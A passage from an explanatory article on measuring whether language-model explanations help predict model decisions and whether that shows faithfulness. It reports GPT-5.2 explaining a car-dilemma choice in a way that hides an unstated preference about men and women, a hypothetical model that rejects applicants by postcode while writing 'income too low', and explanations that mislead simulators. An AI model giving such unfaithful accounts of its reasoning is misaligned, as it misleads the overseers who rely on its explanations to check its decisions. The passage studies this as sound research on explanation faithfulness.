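The averages hide large differences between tasks. Normalised gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, so its explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it wouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. But it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

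In 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. The study calls these explanations "highly misleading", though some of those predictions would have been wrong without the explanation.

The size of the gain also depends on the simulator. Gemini 3 Flash started at 79.4% without explanations and gained about 5 points, while Qwen 3 32B started at 65.0% and gained about 12. Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to overpredict changes in the model's answer. When a model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a different one 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. A simulator that always repeated the original answer would never make that mistake, so it would be a useful second baseline.

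### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation could therefore help without reporting the model's reasons, by reminding the simulator how people usually diagnose heart disease or by making it stick to the original answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. These are the normalised gains for up to three of the strongest models in each family:

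| Family | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation predicted its decisions better than another model's explanation did, and the differences were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain that the model's own explanation did. Using the model's own explanation instead gave roughly one extra correct prediction in every 100 to 200.

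In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet gave a mixture of reasons, including low pay and an entry-level job. The two models disagreed about an altered version of the employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five simulators predicted each model's decision correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

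The swap probably understates how much the explanations reveal. Two models that give the same answer often have similar reasons, in which case either explanation describes both. If two doctors diagnose heart disease from the same chest pain, one doctor's notes will help predict the other's next diagnosis and may also accurately describe the other's reasoning. The small difference is therefore good evidence that explanations contain something specific to the model, but the shared 88% to 95% could come from faithful description, general medical knowledge or both.

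Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reduce the role of general knowledge in another way. They keep only related questions on which the target model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer, so the simulator can't succeed by predicting its own answer. On such questions in two datasets, one about logical entailment and one about justice, reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 1.5 points. After they trained the model to write more predictive reasoning, the gains were 2.4 and 3 points. On a broad test of factual knowledge, training brought no improvement on such questions.

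### Is predictive gain evidence of faithfulness?

Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness. They argue that researchers usually test faithfulness by checking whether some program can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and that simulatability also requires the predictor to be a person. On this view, an explanation can be faithful without being simulatable, and a printout of the model's weights would be an example.

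*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* goes further and treats normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness. A faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, so it should help an observer predict decisions on similar inputs. The researchers compare this to how LIME fits a surrogate around one input. Later work, including *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), has adopted the score. That paper's prompt tells the simulator to predict the model's behaviour rather than answer the question itself. However, Poché and colleagues found that simulators can score well without using explanations.

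The January study accepts Chen and colleagues' description but treats the gain only as a measure of usefulness. It explicitly doesn't claim that the explanations are faithful, since a justification invented afterwards can still help people predict the model's decisions. Hong and Roth repeat in June that an explanation can improve prediction and still be poor in other respects, including faithfulness.

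A written explanation can predict decisions for the wrong reason, as the town's postcode tree did. If a language model screened that town's applications by postcode but wrote "income too low" on every rejection, its explanations would still predict its decisions very well.

The test can miss a reason that the explanation leaves out, depending on how the inputs are changed. Chen and colleagues' method generates questions from the explanation, so it would produce applicants with different incomes but probably none who differ only in postcode. It also drops any question that the explanation doesn't address. The method is therefore good at finding stated reasons that the model doesn't follow, as with the pork belly, but poor at finding reasons that the model left out. Changing records without regard to the explanation can reveal these omissions, as it did with GPT-5.2's unstated preference about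 men and women.

Hase and Potts test for omissions directly. They add a cue to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model's reasoning lets a simulator predict that the answer would change without the cue. On the entailment questions, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms. The improvement didn't carry over well to cues against an answer.

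Models can also be trained to write explanations that predict their decisions well but may not be faithful. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write rules about which requests it would refuse, and rewarded it when the rules fitted its behaviour. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulator, normalised gain on new requests rose from −0.09 to 0.81, making the rules a far better guide to what the model would refuse. But the reward depends only on whether a rule fits the responses, so the model could have learned to summarise its own behaviour much as an outside auditor would, without any access to what causes it to refuse.
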